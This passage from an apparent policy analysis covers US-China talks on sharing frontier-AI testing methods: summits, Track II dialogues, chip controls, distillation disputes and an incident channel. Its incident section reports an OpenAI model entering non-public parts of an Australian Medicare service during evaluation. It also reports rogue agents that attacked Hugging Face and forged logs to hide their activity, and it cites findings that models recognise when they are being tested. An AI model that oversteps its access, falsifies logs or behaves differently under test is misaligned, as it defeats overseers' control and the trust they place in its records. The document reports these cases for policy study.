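These laws still allow researchers to share general methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published its thresholds, test designs and ratings. Official talks could give Chinese researchers clearer permission to explain such work in person, although their government would then control who attends and what they may say.

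### Expertise without authority, and authority without expertise

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act on the results. A government needs to combine technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and no agency in either country does all of these. Leaders can therefore approve talks, as Trump and Xi did in 2026, even when no one is able to turn them into regular technical work.

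In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing models with their developers, but it can neither block a release nor make policy towards China. Its critical assessments of Chinese models also make it an awkward diplomatic partner. In April 2026, the White House removed one CAISI head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China with the president's authority, but he has a small staff and his department has little history in AI.

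China's foreign ministry can speak for the country on AI, but it lacks technical staff and the rank to direct the internet regulator, the security ministries or the army. Several members of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, test models, but the network itself does not. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. American officials, including CAISI's, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers.

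The United States may be closing its gap in a way that makes an exchange harder. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. Trump has also chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his "Super Intelligence Task Force". If the intelligence agencies end up with both the expertise and the authority, the best-qualified American testers will be the least free to talk to Chinese colleagues.

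The gap matters more for an agreement on when companies may release models than for an exchange of general methods. A tester who learns a better way to check a grader can use it without having any power over releases, and needs a superior's approval only to attend the meeting. Asia Society expects expert bodies to do the technical work while political and security officials oversee them.

It also suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than cyberattacks. Neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire biological or nuclear weapons, while Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyber methods especially sensitive. Because of the secrecy around weapons tests, early discussions would still have to be limited to definitions, reporting rules and safeguards.

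### Chips, copying and the American lead

The United States restricts China's access to the chips that companies use to train and run frontier models. Chinese companies could get around those restrictions by renting computing power from data centres abroad, until a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed that route. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small number for frontier work. Because officials feared that traders would pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

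Supporters of chip controls think the controls help safety talks. According to Domino Theory, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, told Politico that China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States has time to develop good rules and can then press China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and spend less time on safety, and both governments would hesitate to regulate.

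Bessent also believes that the American lead makes the talks possible. He told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us". This is plausible, since a country with a secure lead can share a general method that slightly helps its rival without losing that lead. But Bessent also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese testers have less reason to contribute their methods if the United States has already decided that the rules will follow American practices.

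Critics think controls undermine the dialogue. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic does not explain how deeper cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher restrictions. He writes that calling Chinese progress illicit makes technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, though he still expects some cooperation on shared interests.

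The United States and China can exchange testing methods without a bargain over chips, but chip controls can still stop the exchange if one government protests them by refusing to meet. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the fragile improvement in relations.

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns.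 They said the Chinese government was likely aware of them, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The agencies accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. They objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and efforts to get around the companies' controls, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* explains. They said the six companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests.

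China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. It called distillation a common and neutral practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold constructive talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

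This dispute affects testing directly because the six accused companies include the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose tests Americans have good reason to want improved. Full test records could also be used for distillation. Ten attempts at a simulated network, each with Kimi K3's limit of 100 million tokens, can produce up to a billion tokens, although much of that is text the model reads repeatedly. An American company that gave a Chinese partner the complete records of its own model's test might be handing over the kind of data it accuses others of taking. It could describe how the test works without sharing any of this data.

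Despite the accusations and controls, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng 12 days after the September advisory, and both governments pledged further discussions on AI safety. It is less clear whether testers would have shared more if relations had been better.

### Checking what the other side reports

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he doubts that China is a trustworthy partner and thinks talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Two other senators were more open to talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, said the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship, but he wanted to see the details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks because both countries face threats from AI.

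Blumenthal's doubts about trust apply to honest-looking reports as well as to theft. A country could describe its weakest tests and keep its best ones private, or publish only the results that make its models look safe. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. A developer that ran three batches of three attempts would have about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one batch with no successes. It could publish only that batch, which would lead readers to underestimate the danger even though every number in the report was true.

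Chinese testers are less able to check such reports, because the leading American models are closed. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model, according to Asia Society, but in Washington this can sound like a demand for American technology. Even full access to a model would not reveal which tests its developer had run but not reported.

Methods are easier to check than results. If a Chinese team says that a method catches faulty graders, an American team can try it on graders it knows to be faulty. Bad advice would waste some time, and could do more harm if a team replaced a good test with a worse one. Each country should therefore keep its own tests while it tries out the other's ideas. A team could still hold back its best methods, but its partner would be no worse off than without the exchange.

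Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents would not require trust first, because it starts from shared vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the system would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Exchanging testing methods requires less trust than exchanging incident warnings, because testers can take weeks to try out a method, while a warning is hard to verify in the first few hours.

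### What "safety" means in each country

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in AI regulation it also covers political content. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads China's internet regulator, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. When a Chinese company says a model has passed its safety assessment, this may mainly mean that the model avoids forbidden political subjects.

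American officials also bring politics into the subject, though to a lesser degree. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios complained that distillation lets foreign companies undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

A method for testing whether users can get past a model's refusals works the same way whether the model is refusing to help make a pathogen or to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Better safeguard tests could therefore help Chinese censors as well as protect against weapons. This weakens the case for starting with safeguard tests, which seem safer to share than capability evaluations if the only concern is speeding up a rival.

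American testers could limit the problem by sharing only what is already public about safeguards, or by sharing only methods specific to weapons and cyberattack, although those methods are more sensitive. For capability evaluations, testers can avoid most of the confusion by naming the event they want to prevent, such as a model guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and leaving the word "safety" out of the definition.

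## What official talks have achieved

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. No known public report describes officials having exchanged any testing method by then. They came closest on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange testing methods.

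### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

The two delegations wanted to talk about different things. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wanted the United States to ease its limits on technology exports and suggested joint research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). They also wanted the United Nations to have a larger role in setting rules for AI, while American officials put most of their effort into the G7, which China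 does not belong to.

The meeting ended without a decision or a joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found "very limited consensus" in the Chinese account. Many on the American side were dissatisfied, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Some complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion did not seriously engage with frontier risks. The complaint is second-hand and comes from one side, but if accurate, it would help explain why no technical work followed, since diplomats are unlikely to know testing details such as how many attempts a model should get.

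The two sides' goals also left little room for discussing testing methods. Joint research and development would have required sharing far more than general methods, and the Americans were unwilling to work with China on technical projects. Discussing misuse required no technical exchange. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, suggested a middle course in which the two governments could exchange information about how they align frontier systems with human values. No follow-up is publicly known. A few months later the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. These institutes test models, so Chinese officials missed the main occasion that year for governments to compare methods.

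On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The agreement stated a principle but did not require either government to describe its command systems or test anything, and it gave neither a way to check the other's compliance. It therefore shows that the two governments can take a common position on a dangerous use of AI, but not that they can share technical knowledge.

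Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested building on the statement by having other nuclear powers join it and having the United States and China work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Those procedures could eventually require the two countries to compare testing methods.

The United States and China held no further official talks on AI risks for almost two years. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, some people expected the White House to revive the dialogue, but for most of the following year the two governments negotiated mainly about chips.

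### How Mythos revived interest

Geopolitechs argues that Anthropic's Mythos model did much to end this freeze in spring 2026. Mythos could reportedly write programs quickly that broke into a system by using several software flaws in sequence. Anthropic said it could not publish many details because most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched or not yet due for disclosure. Other governments were also worried, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences.

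Bessent worried about AI partly because advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. This helps explain why a Treasury secretary leads the talks with China.

On April 24, a Treasury official told reporters that AI, including AI safety and threats from non-state actors, would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. China's foreign ministry was more cautious. When asked on May 7 who would lead the Chinese side, it said it had no information.

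Geopolitechs suggests two main reasons why a powerful American model would make Washington want to talk to Beijing. If the United States reviewed models like Mythos before release, American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up, unless China did something similar. And if only American companies restricted such models, criminals and terrorists could use Chinese models instead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that Chinese models might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos.

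The evidence that Mythos restarted the talks is circumstantial. The timing fits, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, cited the model in an essay published as the Beijing summit began. But in January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called for new government talks, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Mythos therefore probably explains the change in Washington better than it explains China's willingness to talk.

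Chinese observers also had reservations. According to Geopolitechs, some experts feared that joint evaluations would become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and a proposal to inspect model weights or training data would probably be unacceptable. Others doubted that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next change of government. A limited exchange of general testing methods would avoid many of these problems because it requires neither inspections nor a lasting commitment.

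### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between their governments. It did not say what the dialogue would cover.

Bessent went further, saying during the summit that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He later ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The protocol was still a plan, and the Chinese announcement did not mention it, so the summit produced an agreement to talk rather than a protocol.

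Some Chinese figures raised testing around the time of the summit. Ambassador Xie Feng said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could refer to testing before release but does not commit China to anything. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said the countries could exchange methods for model evaluation and red-teaming, among other subjects, provided that the United States did not define the framework alone. Xiao and Cai were not speaking for the government, but their proposals suggest that the subject is acceptable in Chinese policy circles.

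Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July, but the first session that either government is known to have reported took place in New York on September 20. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which reports that the two sides discussed it. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

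Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the meetings to press for an incident channel. Neither Chinese report mentions testing or whether AI specialists attended.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House summarized the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A passage from it, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version, which is almost identical.

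The American and Chinese accounts differ in two small ways. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording. The phrase "next exchange" suggests both governments counted the New York session as the first.

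Neither passage mentions testing. A dialogue on "risks and benefits" could include it, but could also consist entirely of general statements. China's emphasis was partly on benefits, and on September 28 The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China saw the dialogue as a way to advance the technology. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

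CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. For testing methods, the main gain was a recurring meeting where officials could raise the subject.

### Two agendas for November

A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions at the next session, in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In early October, the social media account, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, named three subjects on which the two sides could make progress: how to classify and grade risks, how to report incidents, and how to place AI governance in a broader framework that gives more countries a voice.

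Bessent described a different agenda on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to share "best practices" on two subjects: how to test advanced models before developers release them, and how to make sure that people's judgement still governs the technology. The Treasury published the prepared text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) gives the same summary of it.

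The following table compares the two agendas, using the eight levels of testing information from most general (1) to most specific (8).

| Subject | Who named it | Testing information it would need |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control | Yuyuan Tantian | Level 1, definitions |
| Which incidents to report, how soon and in what detail | Yuyuan Tantian; Bessent named only the channel | Levels 1 and 2 for the rules, often level 7 for an actual warning |
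| Practices for testing models before release | Bessent | Probably levels 2 and 3, timing and test design |
| Practices for keeping human judgement in command | Bessent | Possibly none |
| A broader international framework | Yuyuan Tantian | None |

Bessent's statement is the clearest official sign that testing methods might be part of the talks. But he expressed only an expectation, which is weaker than an agreement, and "best practices" could mean anything from a detailed discussion of graders to a general presentation on why testing matters.

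No Chinese official is known to have confirmed the plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include testing before release. The omission does not mean that China had refused, since the summary listed no specific areas of work. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hinder it.

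The Chinese agenda is closer to testing than it first appears. Yuyuan Tantian's examples of questions to settle are what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. If officials agreed on written answers, they would have shared useful level 1 information, even if neither government called it an exchange of testing methods.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It attributes no remarks on AI to Trump and does not mention testing, the SI Dialogue or the incident channel.

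Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. This position conflicts with China's interest in a broader international framework. It need not prevent an exchange of testing methods, because a developer that learns of a better way to check a grader is not obliged to use it.

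The most specific claim about AI came from Bessent after he returned. On November 20 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two descriptions of the agreement, one that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and another that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

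The difference matters because a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would probably break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and no agreed text is publicly known. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with both versions but too general to confirm either. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it was firmer because both governments announced it.

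If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding accurately, it is an agreement on a principle that would limit how armed forces use AI. It would not help testers in either country find out whether a model can break into a network. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Better testing in China would be another defence, and his speech ten days earlier had not ruled it out.

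### Whether the SI Dialogue met in November

There is no known report that the SI Dialogue met in November. The governments had not announced a date by November 17, according to EconoTimes. In October, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, was not in charge this time.

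On November 24, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next. A photo caption still listed the next session for November. Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the subject Bessent had named two weeks earlier. This suggests that Abiri did not consider the question settled, though an outside commentator might not know what officials had said in private.

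The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no meeting took place. The New York session in September received one sentence in a Chinese report, and officials could have held a similar session in November without publicising it. They might also have counted a conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. A delay is just as plausible, because the talks Bessent expected by mid-July took place in late September.

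It is not publicly known who took part in any November session, whether technical staff attended, or whether anyone discussed testing. Even without a record of the discussion, a list of participants would help readers judge whether a useful comparison of methods was likely. Such a comparison would be much more likely if CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory had sent people than if only trade negotiators had attended.

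### The incident channel

Both governments agreed in September to set up the incident channel, but there is no known report that it is operating. In early October, Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This suggests that the two sides had agreed on the idea of a channel before settling how it would work. In November, he still described the channel as something the countries had agreed to set up.

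Public statements do not specify who would staff the warning channel, which incidents would justify a warning, or what the other government should do after receiving one. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Yuyuan Tantian raised similar questions from the Chinese side and also wanted deadlines and consequences for a government that failed to report.

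The threshold for a warning could be difficult to set. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether such an event calls for a warning, because the model got into a real government system but caused no known harm and affected neither the United States nor China.

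A warning through the channel that a model has escaped from a test would reveal a result (level 7), whereas advice on how to isolate a test network is a method (level 3). The two governments have therefore agreed to share something more sensitive than general methods, though only in emergencies. A warning could still lead to an exchange of methods if testers in the other country asked how to avoid the same mistake.

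The channel may also be less useful than it sounds. China-US Focus was sceptical of an AI hotline in 2024 because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked poorly. In September the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government is known to have said how the memorandum would work alongside the AI channel if a model's actions looked like a military attack.

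### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known business is mainly trade. AsiaOne reported that the leaders still had to finalise tariff cuts and decide the future of a tariff truce. No published AI agenda is known.

AI could still come up. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and they could include the SI Dialogue in it. Setting a date for technical staff to meet would help an exchange of testing methods more than another statement about human control would. The leaders would only need to name the people who may discuss the methods and say what those people may share.

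## What researchers and companies have exchanged outside official talks

American and Chinese experts have met to discuss AI risks since 2019, and some have jointly called for tests of frontier models. There is no public evidence that these meetings led any developer to adopt a testing method. Publishing testing methods has done more to spread them. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks that Carnegie Mellon University had made public.

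### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants try out ideas in private and that both governments can deny any connection with the results. He thinks this helps officials, who rarely have time for long studies of their own.

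The dialogue has produced some joint writing. In 2020 John Allen, then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying of Tsinghua published an essay on reducing the risks of AI, especially in war. In 2024 the two institutions released a glossary of AI terms that experts from both countries had worked on. A glossary is level 1 information on the scale from general to specific. It could keep two delegations from misunderstanding each other's terms, but testers could not use it to run a test.

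It is hard to tell how much the dialogue influenced the official 2024 talks in Geneva. Edelman said only that Track II participants can hope to contribute better ideas, and he claimed no special access to governments. Ryan Hass, another American participant, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. By then the experts had been meeting for more than four years, but their contacts had evidently not prepared the officials for a technical discussion.

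The experts have learned which dangers worry the other side. Edelman said Chinese participants share American concerns about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and that people in Beijing admit the technology is moving faster than their government. Xiao has since proposed official exchanges on evaluation methods. This suggests the dialogue helps develop proposals, but it does not show that anyone has changed how they test AI.

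American companies joined a separate series of private talks in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to the *Financial Times*, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the talks could influence testing at those companies only indirectly.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

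The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal more directly with testing. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua, Russell in California and Bengio in Montreal. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

The participants in Beijing agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks, or deceive its makers or regulators. They wanted developers to have to prove that a model would not cross these lines. They also called for investment in red-teaming and in automated evaluation under human oversight, so that testing could keep up with the models.

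In Venice they asked governments to require a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, for models above certain thresholds. In Shanghai they added that developers should run thorough internal tests and bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model.

These statements cover who should test, when and for what, which is information at levels 1 and 2, but not how to test. For example, a team testing for self-copying would still have to decide which tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow, and whether it counts as copying if the model moves its weights but fails to start the new copy.

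Shanghai AI Laboratory made some of those decisions for its 2025 tests, which covered several of the dangers in the Beijing statement and used its term "red line". The statement may have influenced the tests, but Western developers were already testing for the same dangers.

Most participants are academics, though some run companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (then called Zhipu), took part in Beijing. His company later delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test the model's safeguards, which is consistent with the statement. But the company cited the model's hacking ability as its reason, and the two-year gap makes it hard to show that the statement directly influenced the decision.

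### Reports and promises with signatories in both countries

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. *TIME* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

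The report gives testers in both countries a common account of what can go wrong. The 2026 edition, for instance, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A Chinese developer could respond by making its tests look more like ordinary use. But the report collects findings that are already public and does not track which developers act on them.

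Companies promised more in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first and four joined later. Three of the 20 are Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. The signatories agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how they would test for severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

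By the end of 2025 the testing organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Z.ai has since come closest by helping to write the 2026 open-weight framework, the best example of a Chinese developer publicly endorsing foreign ideas about testing. Z.ai would give stronger evidence of adoption by publishing full results from applying the framework to one of its own models.

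### The proposal that companies police themselves

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. The report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, attributes the proposal to one anonymous source. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. Bessent and He Lifeng, the leaders Reuters' sources had named, nevertheless met on September 20, about when the sources had expected. This makes the sources' account more credible.

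The proposal does not specify what the companies would share. Warnings about attacks would probably include details such as the accounts an attacker used or how an AI agent hid its activity. Days before the report, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed that nearly 700 rogue agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by forging logs, according to The Jerusalem Post. A company could advise others to keep a second copy of their logs where an agent cannot reach it. That advice is general enough to share with a rival, but the logs themselves could reveal how the agents got in.

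No company is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the proposal. The closest to a response came on September 23, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei suggested starting with simple agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to check compliance and a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both were addressing governments, and neither announced an exchange with a Chinese company.

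Amodei wrote on September 12 that leading developers must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, concluded that the executives mainly wanted to protect their market position. A Chinese company that believed this would have little reason to report its own incidents to them.

OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three American companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If that body publishes its testing standards, Chinese developers could benefit even if they cannot join.

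### How much friendlier testers share

Exchanges between allies and between American companies show how much testers share when they trust each other more than American and Chinese testers do. In November 2024, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched a network of AI safety institutes that does not include China.

For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, skill in several languages and tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. The teams found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. They discovered this only by running the same test on the same model, which supports the argument that testers learn things from working together that published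 reports leave out.

In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They translated thousands of prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English and that people needed to check a model's grading. Chinese testers would have been obvious partners for the Mandarin tests, which covered subjects far less sensitive than weapons.

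Another exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation, according to NIST. The list is public, so Chinese testers can read the network's written conclusions even though they are excluded from the joint work.

In mid-2025 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some protections relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons.

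The companies shared access and results (levels 7 and 8) but did not have to hand over their private task sets. The proposed American-Chinese exchange would do almost the reverse, covering general methods but leaving out access and results. The arrangement was practical because the models were already on sale. But neither company offers its services in China, so a similar arrangement with a Chinese developer would first require an exception to that policy.

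OpenAI and Anthropic did not make their arrangement to test each other's models permanent. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to a new agreement. It would have been legally binding and covered only models already on the market, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. Their lawyers discussed the draft earlier in the year. Since two companies in the same city needed lawyers to work out these terms, an American and a Chinese company would probably find it much harder.

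### What CAISI has learned without China's cooperation

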